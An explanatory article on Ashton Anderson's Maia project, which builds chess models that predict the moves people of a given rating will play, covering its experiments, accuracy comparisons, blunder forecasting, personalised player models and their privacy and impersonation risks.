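# Ashton Anderson's case for AI that models human behavior

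## What Anderson argues and why he studies it in chess

Ashton Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. He leads Maia, a project that builds chess programs to predict the moves people will make, whereas other chess programs look for the best move. Chess is his test case for a more general claim. Anderson and his co-authors argue that when an AI system is superhuman, meaning better at a task than the best people, researchers should not only make it stronger but also model what people of a given skill do, so that those people can learn from the system and work with it.

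Microsoft Research's *Project Maia* page traces the project to a conversation between Anderson, a former postdoc in the company's New York lab, and Siddhartha Sen, a researcher there who shared his love of chess. Computers had been beating everyone for years, and the two wondered whether people could get more out of that than defeat and a recommended move with no explanation. The question was close to Sen's main work on decisions in Microsoft's cloud computing. In May 2020, he told the Microsoft Research Podcast that "we're a little too quick to apply AI", and that he wanted to find out where human solutions are good and how machine solutions could complement them.

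The other two members of the original group were Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Reid McIlroy-Young, then a PhD student at Toronto. The four set out their case in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which they presented at a data-mining conference that August with McIlroy-Young as first author. Most of the argument appears in joint papers like this one. Anderson's own comments on it come mainly from press interviews in 2021.

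### Engines and ratings

A chess engine is a program that chooses or evaluates moves. Two engines matter for Maia. In 2020, Stockfish searched a tree of possible moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions with rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that changed computer chess in 2017. Leela also searches ahead, but it judges positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself.

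IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anderson and his co-authors say computers have been definitively better than humans at chess since 2005. Today an ordinary desktop computer can run an engine stronger than Deep Blue.

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from results against other rated players. It rises a lot after a win over a much stronger opponent and very little after a win over a weak one. The best-known system is Elo, and Lichess, the free website that supplies Maia's data, uses a descendant of it called Glicko-2. Elo's formula predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player who outrates an opponent by *d* points can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A gap of 200 gives 0.76, close to the 75% that *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young,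 Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports for Lichess.

The average Lichess rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. At the extremes, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) point to players 2600 points apart, or thirteen of those 75% steps, in *Maia-2*, their paper on the second generation of the model.

### The argument

Reduced to its premises, the case that Anderson and his co-authors make runs like this:

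1. People keep doing some tasks after AI has surpassed them.
2. AI solves those tasks in ways that people find hard to learn from and that may be unsafe for them to copy.
3. Predicting what people will decide, case by case and at each level of skill, helps to close that gap.
4. So fidelity to human behavior deserves to be a goal of its own.

The 2020 paper acknowledges that people will probably stop doing some tasks themselves, such as solving large systems of equations. In other areas, Anderson and his coauthors expect people to stay involved for one of three reasons. The transition may be long, with people and algorithms working together in the meantime. Regulations may require human oversight of important decisions. Or people may just enjoy the activity.

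Chess supports only one of these reasons, enjoyment. No law requires humans to play it, yet people played more than a billion games online in 2019. Someone who plays for fun has no reason to let a machine play instead, but a bank that assesses loans might have several reasons to automate. The popularity of chess is therefore weak evidence of how long people will keep making decisions in medicine or lending, and the premise needs to be checked separately for each field.

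Chess engines illustrate the claim that superhuman AI is hard to learn from. An engine may recommend a sacrifice that wins only if the player then finds five exact moves in a row. A player who cannot find them would have done better with a less ambitious move. Anderson's research group, CSSLab (2020), made this point when it launched Maia that August, saying that the move Stockfish would play is not always the one an average player should play. Tang and colleagues add that comparing your game with an engine's choices makes it obvious how near-perfect play would have improved on yours, but not how you could reach that level.

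The measured evidence for this premise is limited. The 2020 experiments tested how often engines pick the same moves as people, not how much people learn from engines. Strong players, at least, seem to learn a lot from them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that people use engines to prepare for games, and TNW complained in *This AI chess engine aims to help human players* (2021) that top-level players increasingly follow strategies the machines produced. The premise looks safest when restricted to ordinary players, which is how CSSLab stated it.

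Anderson explains the value of predicting human play mostly in terms of mistakes. In an interview for the University of Toronto's *To err is not just human*, published in 2021, he said that existing engines point out every departure from perfect play but "can't separate out what you should work on". A program that can predict which errors are typical of a given rating could do that sorting. In January of that year, he had told TNW that there are also mistakes people probably shouldn't work on, "because they are still too difficult". He put the idea more generally in the Toronto interview, saying that if the researchers captured human style, ability and "crucially, human errors", then maybe they would have a chess AI "much easier to learn from and play with".

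Anderson and his co-authors want a model to agree with people on each individual decision, because a program can perform as well as a person overall and still make different mistakes. For example, two doctors might each judge correctly whether a disease is present in 90 of 100 patients. If their errors fall on different patients, they disagree about 20 of the 100, and you could not use one doctor's record to predict which patients the other will get wrong. Anderson and his co-authors also want a model that users can tune to different levels of expertise, since a beginner and a master will often choose different moves in the same position.

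The group has varied in how strongly it ties assistance and teaching to predicting human behavior. In 2020 it called narrowing the gap between human and algorithmic approaches "a basic step" toward systems that assist and teach. In 2022 it wrote that this "could provide a path" to such systems. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (July 2025), Tang, Jiao and colleagues called capturing human decision-making style "a prerequisite" for teaching and collaboration informed by algorithms.

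That last version seems too strong, and the same paper cites a reason to doubt it. Schut and colleagues found in 2023 that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, encodes chess knowledge that people did not have and that researchers could teach them. So people can learn from a superhuman system in at least one way that does not start from a model like Maia. This doesn't undermine the premise as numbered above, that prediction *helps*, because a teacher who can guess what a pupil will do next has an advantage over one who can't, even if other ways of teaching exist.

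### A separate goal, without giving up strength

The conclusion is about what researchers should aim for. The 2020 paper describes its problem as "distinct from maximizing the performance of AI against an absolute standard". It replaces the usual question in computer chess, which move a player should make, with "What move will a human at this skill level play?", and the right answer is sometimes a terrible move. In *Research talk*, a presentation at a Microsoft event, McIlroy-Young (2021) gave another reason to build such models, which is that people may have to deal with AI agents that act independently.

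Developers can accept this argument and still build strong systems. The University of Toronto article fairly describes Maia as "trading raw power for a more human-like playing style", since the program aims for the human move even when a better one exists. But a strong engine is still needed alongside it, because a tutoring program that only predicted what its pupils tend to do couldn't judge whether their moves were good. The 2020 study relied on Stockfish's evaluations to decide which moves counted as mistakes. Maia Chess announced in July 2025 that users of the project's website can see each move through "two lenses", one from a traditional engine and one from the model of human play. Tang and colleagues likewise imagine teaching tools that draw on "both human trajectories and objective performance".

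The most recent and most explicit paper is *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), with Anderson as senior author. It describes building systems that are "simultaneously high-performing and human-compatible" as a central goal of AI, and calls this a "dual goal". It also offers some evidence that the two halves don't conflict. One neural-network design added more than 100 Elo points to the strength of the chess engine Leela and, in a version called Maia-3, predicted human moves better than any earlier model. But the engine and the human model are separate networks, one trained on engine self-play and the other on human games. The paper therefore shows that one architecture can serve both goals, but it doesn't produce a single trained system that does both.

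### Behavior is not values

In the title of the 2020 paper, Anderson's group uses "aligning" to mean bringing a system's "observable behavior", the moves it makes, closer to that of people. *Behavioral alignment* in this sense is agreement between a model's decisions and the decisions people make. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment in AI safety, which is getting a system to pursue what its users or designers want, or to act on good values.

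The two notions differ whenever somebody errs. A beginner who wants to win may still leave her queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. A program that served her intentions would move the queen to safety, while a behaviorally aligned one would predict that she leaves it there. Stockfish is aligned with her goal of winning but not with her behavior, since it makes moves she would never think of.

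Agreement in behavior also does not show how the model reaches its decisions. A network that matches a club player's moves may choose them differently than the player does. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), by researchers outside the Maia project, makes the general point that a machine can be human-like at one level of analysis without being so at the others.

Behavioral alignment also doesn't determine how people will use the predictions. Researchers have long modeled opponents in games such as poker in order to beat them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say they instead want an already superhuman system to teach people and interact with them, not to exploit their weaknesses. But a model that predicts a player's mistakes is useful to both a coach and an opponent. In *The human side of AI for chess*, a Microsoft Research blog post from November 2020, the four original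 authors acknowledged that personalized models of players raise questions about misuse.

### Three requirements for a model system

A model system is a simple, well-measured setting that researchers study to learn about harder ones, as biologists do with fruit flies. Anderson and his co-authors list three things they need from a model system.

The first is a task at which AI is already superhuman. If a program played worse than experts, it might fail to match their moves simply because it wasn't good enough to find them. A superhuman system could cover the full range of human skill. Chess has met this condition since 2005.

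They also need a very large number of human decisions, each recorded with its context. Lichess stores the position each player faced, the move chosen and the time spent on it. By 2020 the site had hosted over a billion games and was adding more than a million a day. Its cheat detection matters because players who secretly consult an engine add machine moves to the human data. One limitation is that most of the behavior they study is quick online play rather than the slow deliberation of a serious tournament. Players typically have between 3 and 10 minutes each for a whole game, though the researchers left out the very fastest formats, where people worry more about the clock than about their moves.

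The last requirement is a wide range of expertise, so that researchers can test a model at many skill levels. In 2020, Lichess's players ranged from complete amateurs to Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, all rated on one scale. The first experiments used only nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1999, which include most players on the site but exclude the weakest beginners and the masters.

Meeting these requirements for good measurement makes chess a good place to find out whether a model can predict human decisions at all, but it doesn't show whether people in other fields want or need such a model. Anderson said in the 2021 University of Toronto interview that the approach could extend to other areas of AI. When he opened the Maia website to everyone in July 2025, his *Show HN* (2025) post on the forum Hacker News discussed only "human-AI collaboration in chess". The 2020 paper had already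 described the obstacle to going further, stating that in general it "remains difficult even to define the question precisely". A chess player picks one of a few dozen legal moves, and the record shows which, but a doctor's or a judge's decision rarely comes with such a complete list of alternatives.

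## Why a weakened engine does not play like a person

The simplest way to make a chess engine suitable for ordinary players is to weaken it, and chess sites already do this. In 2020, Lichess let people play against eight versions of an engine, each with a different limit on how far ahead it could search. This method, called attenuation, weakens a strong system by reducing one parameter, such as its search depth or the length of its training. If attenuated engines played like people, Maia would be unnecessary. McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson wrote in their 2020 paper that chess players doubted these engines played like people, but that there seemed to be no measurements either way.

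### Equal scores, different decisions

Two doctors with the same success rate can still disagree about many patients, depending on how much their errors overlap. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and share *k* errors. Each then errs alone on 20 − *k* questions, so they disagree on 2 × (20 − *k*). With the same scores, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 questions, if all their errors coincide, to 40, if none do. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 32.

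Chess leaves even more room for disagreement. Two systems that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer, but two players can make different mistakes in a position with 30 legal moves. A rating is based only on wins, draws and losses, so an engine could have the same rating as a club player while seldom choosing the same moves.

Anderson's group compared decisions one at a time using move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a model's top prediction is the move the person played.

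### Testing weakened engines

The group sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, each 100 points wide, and kept only games between two players in the same band. They drew 10,000 games from each band. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and every move made with less than 30 seconds left, when people may play almost at random. About 500,000 positions remained in each band.

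The researchers wanted high accuracy, but they also wanted a version that imitates 1300-rated players to predict those players best and do worse on players rated above or below them.

Limiting Stockfish's search depth did not make it predict human moves well or match a particular skill level. Anderson and his co-authors tested 15 versions, with search depths from 1 to 15, and these matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest version was the best predictor of even fairly weak players, although it played far better chess than they did. Accuracy did not rise steadily with depth, since a depth of 5 gave worse predictions than a depth of 1. Depths 11 and 15 were almost equally accurate, yet they picked the same move in only 69% of positions.

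The experiment did not establish why, but the way a depth limit works may explain it. A depth-limited engine calculates very precisely up to a fixed number of moves ahead and considers nothing beyond that. Club players, by contrast, may follow one forcing line for many moves and overlook a simple threat on the other side of the board.

Leela looked more promising because many commentators thought that AlphaZero, the program it copies, played in a more human style. It can also be weakened in a different way from Stockfish. Its network starts out moving at random and improves through self-play, so the researchers tested eight snapshots from earlier in its training. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, better than any Stockfish version, but none was much better at predicting one skill level than another. One snapshot of intermediate strength matched 40% of moves whether the players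 were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A network that learns from its own games apparently does not go through the same stages as human learners.

These experiments tested only two of the ways to weaken an engine, but a more recent test points to the same conclusion. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) reported that a version of Stockfish limited to the player's own rating chose the same move as the human only 24–40% of the time. Marcus is a developer who sells a rival to Maia, but that gives him little reason to misreport Stockfish, which the Maia researchers had also found to be a poor match for human play.

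### How Maia learns human moves

Maia keeps most of Leela's design. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The main change is that the network learns from human games instead of self-play.

The group trained nine networks, one for each rating band, on 12 million human games each. That many self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. The group also gave each network the last six moves by each side, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Maia evaluates the position once and predicts the most probable move, without searching ahead.

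The table shows where some of the models in the 2020 experiment did best.

| Model | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest snapshot | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest snapshot | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

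Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated near those in its training data, usually one band higher, and its accuracy fell for players rated further above or below that. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 model predicting 1100-rated players, reached 46% accuracy, equal to the best result of any engine on any band. Maia beat Leela by about the same margin whether a position had one clearly best move or several good ones, so easy positions don't explain its lead.

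Targeting Maia models to particular skill levels has a real but fairly small effect. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions, so most of what they learned is common to players across that range.

### Why search made prediction worse

Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, which is surprising because search is essential to Leela's strength. The researchers used ten "rollouts", each of which follows a promising line a little further and evaluates where it leads. Adding more rollouts made no difference.

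Search likely makes a program worse at predicting human moves because it looks for the strongest move rather than the one people would most often play. Suppose a capture looks natural but loses to a quiet reply, and 60% of players at some rating play it. A good model of those players ranks the capture first. If search is added, it finds the reply and ranks a safer move above the capture, so the program plays better but predicts those players less accurately.

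If this explanation is right, search should hurt predictions less when the players are good enough to see the reply themselves. Allie, a chess model that treats the moves of a game much as a language model treats words, provides some evidence for this. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict both people's moves and how long they think. One version, Allie with adaptive search, searches more where it predicts a person would think longer. It predicted players rated 2300 and above better than Allie did without search, although overall accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. The 2020 result therefore holds for the amateurs Maia was built to imitate and the kind of search the group tried, but not as a general rule about predicting people.

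### Maia-3 and what its 57% means

Accuracy has improved since 2020, but not dramatically. Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer paper (May 2026) compared several generations of models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, a test set that Zhang and colleagues built for Allie. Maia-2, shown in the table, is a single network that replaced the nine separate ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
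|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the model nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model not designed for chess, predicted human moves more accurately than both earlier Maias. One advantage was that it could use the preceding moves, which Maia and Maia-2 did not have in this comparison. Move history explains only part of Maia-3's lead. When Monroe and colleagues removed it from a small version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.0%, still higher than that of the much larger Maia-2. Maia-3's training data may explain some of the rest, since it is newer and comes entirely from blitz games like those in the test.

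Chessformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how much information each square should draw from every other. It adjusts these connections to the position. For example, two squares far apart on a diagonal may be closely connected for a bishop, but hardly at all once pawns block the way. Chessformer also takes both players' ratings as inputs, so one network covers every skill level.

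Maia-3 improved most at predicting very strong players, with accuracy up to 5 percentage points higher than the best earlier model without search. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting them takes a better model. If 1,000 players of the same rating reach a position and 500 of them choose the most popular move, no model given only the position and their rating can be right more than half the time. So no model with the same information as Maia-3 could correctly predict all of the 43% of moves it misses.

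This also means that percentages from different test sets are not comparable. In Marcus's blitz test, Maia-3 matched 48.1% of moves by players rated 600–1000 and 62.6% by those above 2600, so adding masters to a test would raise the score without improving the model. The match rate also varies with the time left on the clock. The model in Dziwniel and Lu's *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) matched 54.8% of moves when players had more than half their time left and 59.6% when they had between 5% and 20%.

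Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports 55.23% for a model of only 15 million parameters, tested on slower "rapid" games. Someone would have to run Otter and Maia-3 on the same positions to tell whether Otter is 2 points worse, or better for its size. Dziwniel and Lu made their comparison properly by first reproducing Maia-3's 57.1% on the original test, then running Maia-3 on their own test.

### Do strength and human likeness conflict?

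Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and task performance "need not be opposing goals". Their results support this well as a claim about how to design networks. Their method of connecting squares raised a small model's accuracy at predicting human moves from 54.7% with a simpler method to 55.4%, and it also added 83 Elo points to a small network trained to play well.

The engine and Maia-3 were deliberately trained separately, because whenever a player is about to make a mistake, the best move and the most accurate prediction are different moves, whatever the architecture. A single network could perhaps produce either one on request, since Maia-3 already changes its predictions with the rating it is given.

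The goals conflict most when the model is predicting weaker players, the people Anderson most wants to help. In the 2020 tests, the best engines began to catch up with Maia at predicting players rated above 1900, because strong people and strong engines choose the same move more often.

### Accurate predictions at the wrong strength

Monroe and colleagues measured human compatibility by move-matching accuracy. A model can do well on that measure and still play at the wrong strength.

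If 60% of 1200-rated players chose the same sound move in every position and the other 40% made various mistakes, a program that always played the most common move would match them 60% of the time, which is an excellent score. It would also never make a mistake, so it would beat nearly all of them. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues, explains this mathematically by showing that a model that sticks to its most probable outputs is in effect taking a majority vote of the people it learned from. When the researchers trained a chess model only on players below a certain rating, it outplayed all of them, but only when it kept to its most probable moves.

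Choosing moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities should bring mistakes back at their natural rate. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Allie in a study of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated 1100, Allie performed like an 1134-rated player, which is close to ideal. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed like a player rated only 2136. Maia did about as badly at that level, though its training data included no players rated above 1999.

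One reason may be that rare errors barely reduce accuracy but lose games. Marcus gives the example of a model that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on strange blunders. It would blunder about twice in a 40-move game, and a strong opponent needs only one blunder to win.

Adaptive search largely solved the problem for Allie. Averaged across skill levels, the gap between its strength and its opponents' fell from 127 Elo points to 49, and it performed at 2528 against 2500-rated players. Its move-matching accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Since the versions with and without adaptive search predicted moves almost equally well but were very different opponents, a high accuracy score can't replace a test of playing strength.

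A model without clock data has a similar problem. Dziwniel and Lu trained two otherwise similar models and gave only one of them the players' remaining time. This improved overall accuracy by just 0.7 points. But when players were down to their last 5% of time, they made serious errors on 11.6% of moves. The model with clock data made them on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The model without clock data had learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it played too well when people were rushing. Maia-3 doesn't get clock data either, and its training data leaves out these time scrambles.

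In October 2026, Marcus compared Maia-3 with his own Chessbook-1 and with Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie. On 28,000 blitz positions, Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of moves and the other two 57.3% each, a statistical tie. His grades for matching players' strength differed much more: 81 out of 100 for Chessbook-1, 56 for Maia-3 and 48 for Allie 2.0. He says Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale.

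Marcus devised the grades and sells the product that came first, so the ranking needs an independent check. He does report results that don't favor him, and he rates Allie 2.0 the best predictor overall. On the Allie team's own page, *Allie the Chess Bot*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues say only that version 2 performs significantly better, runs faster and supports all time controls, which leaves little to compare with his figures. Still, his general complaint that accurate predictors can play at the wrong strength agrees with the academic studies' findings.

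Even a model with exactly the right strength at every rating would not play like any one person. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a Maia-3-based model of individual playing styles, notes that the Maia models capture "the population at a skill level". A program that draws each move separately from that population may attack recklessly on one move, as some 1500-rated players would, and retreat on the next, as others would.

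## Predicting mistakes in order to teach

Anderson hopes that a model of human play can pick out the errors worth studying from an engine's long list. In a blog post for Microsoft Research, the original Maia group suggested that Maia could sort a player's blunders into predictable and random ones, and that the player should work on the predictable ones.

Suppose a 1500-rated player makes two blunders in a game that an engine scores the same, each lowering her chance of winning by 30 percentage points. First she takes a pawn with her knight, and a quiet bishop move traps the knight. A model gives that capture a probability of 45% for players rated 1500 and 10% for players rated 1900, which suggests that players at her level tend to miss the trap and stronger players have learned to see it. A lesson on trapped pieces could therefore help her in other games. If the probability were 45% at both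 ratings, the mistake would be predictable but probably too hard for her to fix. Later she puts a rook where a pawn can take it, a move to which the model gives a probability of 1% at either rating. This looks like a lapse of attention, so she would have little to learn from studying it.

All this depends on human mistakes having a pattern. Even when someone leaves a queen to be taken for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. The Maia group had thought weaker players might just mix more random blunders into otherwise good play, in which case no model could have predicted their errors.

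### What makes a mistake likely

Anderson was studying chess errors before Maia existed. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan tried to predict whether players would make a mistake, rather than which move they would choose. To define error without relying on an engine's evaluation, they used only positions with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved completely. A database called a tablebase gives the result of each position under perfect play. A move counted as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

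They collected 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online chess server and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments. Then they compared three possible predictors of error: the player's rating, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Their basic measure of difficulty, which they called blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If it is *β*, a simple formula roughly reproduces how often people err:

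error rate = *β* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*)

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When five of ten legal moves are blunders, the formula gives an error rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine of ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

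Difficulty was by far the best predictor of blunders. On a set of amateur moves in which half were blunders, so guessing would score 50%, a model given only the position's difficulty was right 75% of the time. Ratings alone gave 55% and time alone 53%, and adding both to difficulty didn't improve the result. Anderson and colleagues also asked 720 visitors from chess forums to say in which of two positions a player had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model, which had the advantage of the tablebase.

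A teacher still needs to consider skill. When a pupil reviews a finished game, the difficulty of each position is fixed, so the remaining question is why some people err there and others don't. When the researchers held the exact position constant, rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. They also found a few common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking didn't seem to explain this, because these were winning positions where a blunder could bring no later benefit.

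### Forecasting blunders in ordinary games

Tablebases don't cover the crowded positions where most of a game takes place. For those, McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson returned to Stockfish in 2020 and counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained a neural network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, given the position, both players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's evaluation.

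On a test set that was half blunders, the network was right 71.7% of the time. A random forest, the best of the standard baseline methods, was right 63.0% of the time with the same information about each move. Some of that gap may come from training data, since the baselines learned from only 3 million moves. A simpler neural network reached 66.0%. The researchers also tried using Maia's move predictions to forecast blunders, but the specialized network did far better.

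The paper's higher figure, 76.9%, comes from a different task. Another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who faced a position had blundered, using only positions that had come up more than ten times. Grouping players together averages out individual lapses, which probably makes the task easier. But positions from the middle of a game seldom recur in other games, so nearly all the positions used came from openings and endings.

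Such forecasts would be more useful during play if blunders were common. Suppose the network correctly classifies 72% of blunders and 72% of sound moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put blunders at roughly 35% of moves in their later sample of fast games. At that rate, the network would give about 25 correct warnings and 18 false ones per 100 moves. If only 10% of moves were blunders, it would give about 7 correct warnings and 25 false ones. False alarms matter much less after the game, when an engine has already found the blunders and the model only has to help choose among them.

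### Predictions that fit together across ratings

To find mistakes that a player is ready to stop making, a tutor has to compare predictions for her rating with predictions for the ratings just above it. The original Maia was bad at this because its nine networks were trained separately. A difference between the predictions of two neighboring networks might reflect a real difference in skill or just chance variation in training. Tang and colleagues write in their paper on Maia-2 that the old models might predict that players handle a position correctly at one level, make a horrible mistake at the next, and handle it correctly again at the one after.

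Maia-2, the single network that replaced them, takes both players' ratings as inputs. The first part of the network turns the position into a set of learned features. The model also learns a list of numbers for each rating band, and the lists for the player to move and the opponent adjust how much weight each feature gets. Most of the network is therefore shared across all levels. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games and oversampled games between players of unequal strength, which the first Maia had left out. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in at most 6%.

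The researchers then checked in 100,000 positions whether the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. It did in 1% of positions with the original Maia and in 27% with Maia-2. They also counted the positions where the predicted move changed from a wrong one to the correct one as the rating rose, and didn't change back. These made up about 17% of positions with the original Maia and 22% with Maia-2.

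One tiny dip anywhere in the rating range is enough to fail the test, so a result of 27% is better than it may sound. Even a good model should not score 100%, because stronger players really do err more in some positions.

I would be more cautious about the paper's statement that Maia-2 "directly captures how people improve".

The games at each rating come from different people, so the model learns how 1700-rated players differ from 1500-rated ones. Those differences may not match how a particular 1500-rated player changes on the way to 1700. Some people at 1500 took up the game last year, and others have been at that level for decades. Researchers could test whether they do match by following the same players' games over several years.

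### Learning one player's habits

A good coach also knows how a pupil differs from others at the same level. McIlroy-Young and colleagues doubted at first that a model could learn this, because individual differences might be too faint to detect. They fine-tuned a separate model for each of 400 people by taking the version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players and training it further on that person's games. On average, the personal models predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best ordinary Maia. The gain depended heavily on how many games the player had on record.

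| Games by the player | Ordinary Maia nearest in rating | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The researchers proposed using these models to choose training material by finding blunders that the personal model rated as more likely than the general model did. The player found those positions hard, the personal model predicted the error, and other people tend to avoid it, which suggests that it can be fixed. One weakness is that the general model in their comparison was always the one for 1900-rated players. A mistake by a 1500-rated player could pass the test because it is typical at that rating, even if it is not a personal habit.

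Few people could use a method that needs 5,000 of their games. Tang and colleagues estimate that playing that many takes around 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it. Their alternative, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. They first train Maia-2 further on "prototype" players with long records, drawn evenly from all skill levels, and learn a separate list of numbers for each player. A second network then compares a newcomer's moves with the prototypes and finds the most similar ones. A weighted average of their lists gives the newcomer a starting list, which is adjusted using the 20 games.

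With 20 games per player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the older method achieved with 5,000. With 500 games, it reached only 53.7%. The method still needs a lot of data, but most of it comes from other people. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) notes that each prototype requires around 2,500 games.

### Recognizing and imitating a player

A model of someone's habits can also be used to identify that person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on a set of games by an unnamed player from the group and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. With 10 games, this identified the right player 86% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. With 100 games, the figure was 98%.

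An advantage of 4 or 5 percentage points can single out one person in 400 because it accumulates over many moves. In 100 games a player makes roughly 4,000 moves. A model with a 5-point advantage would correctly predict about 200 more of them than the other models, while chance would typically shift the total by only about 30.

Much of the evidence that identifies a player is in the openings, which people tend to repeat. Without the first five moves by each side, accuracy with 10 games fell from 86% to 47%. With only the moves after each side's fifteenth, it fell to 11%. Mistakes also help identify players. When the researchers used only blunders from 100 games, accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%. Maia4All's matching network can choose among more candidates, and it picked the right player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy from about 20 games.

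Someone could use these methods to identify a player who has opened an account under another name. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed usernames from their data, though the games were already public. They also warn that a cheater might use a personal model to evade detection systems, which flag play that doesn't seem human.

Anderson co-wrote *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which defines a mimetic model as one trained on a specific person's data to simulate what that person would do in new situations. The paper distinguishes the target, whom the model imitates, from the model's creator, its operator and the people who interact with it. Many of the risks arise because the target may have no say in what the others do.

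Impersonation is the most obvious danger. A scammer could keep up a long conversation while posing as someone the victim trusts. But the paper focuses more on harms that remain when everyone knows a model is involved. A chess player could practice against a model of next week's opponent, take back moves and try again, or have an engine search the model for weaknesses. A job applicant could rehearse with a model of the interviewer until the answers worked. Private rehearsal lets people learn how someone reacts without revealing something of themselves, as they ordinarily would have to.

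A popular tutor could use a mimetic model to give practice games to thousands of students, but an employer could use the same model to replace the tutor. More accurate models can also make some harms worse. People would dismiss an offensive remark or foolish move from a crude imitation, but if the model usually imitates someone accurately, they might blame that person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also imagine models playing out matches that never happened, such as Bobby Fischer's forfeited 1975 title defense against Anatoly Karpov. *Amadeus* (2026) offers a way to check such simulations. It trains models of individual players on data that excludes their games against each other, has the models play each other, and compares the results with the real games.

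### Explaining moves in words

Maia can show that a mistake is common but can't explain it. Anderson's group has recently been studying whether language models could. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests them on 3,500 questions, ranging from the rules of chess to choosing the comment that best describes a position. Of the models tested in October 2025, GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 79.3%. It got 97% of the rules questions right but only 40% of those on which side was better and by how much, where guessing would give 20%. Some of its errors came from misreading the board, including seeing pieces that weren't there.

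In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to combine a chess engine's knowledge with a language model's fluency. Stockfish solved a set of chess puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash explained each solution as if it were working out the answer itself. The researchers trained a small language model, C1, on these explanations, then rewarded it for finding the right first move in new puzzles. C1 solved 48.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.7% for GPT-5. C1's answers were about 180 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 12,000 for GPT-5, and the shorter answers would suit a learner better.

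The score counts only first moves, so it doesn't measure whether the explanations are right or whether anyone would understand them. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning on harder puzzles may not reflect the logic of the solution. C1 also learned from Stockfish rather than Maia, so it can try to explain why a move is best but has no model of why a 1500-rated player would have preferred another.

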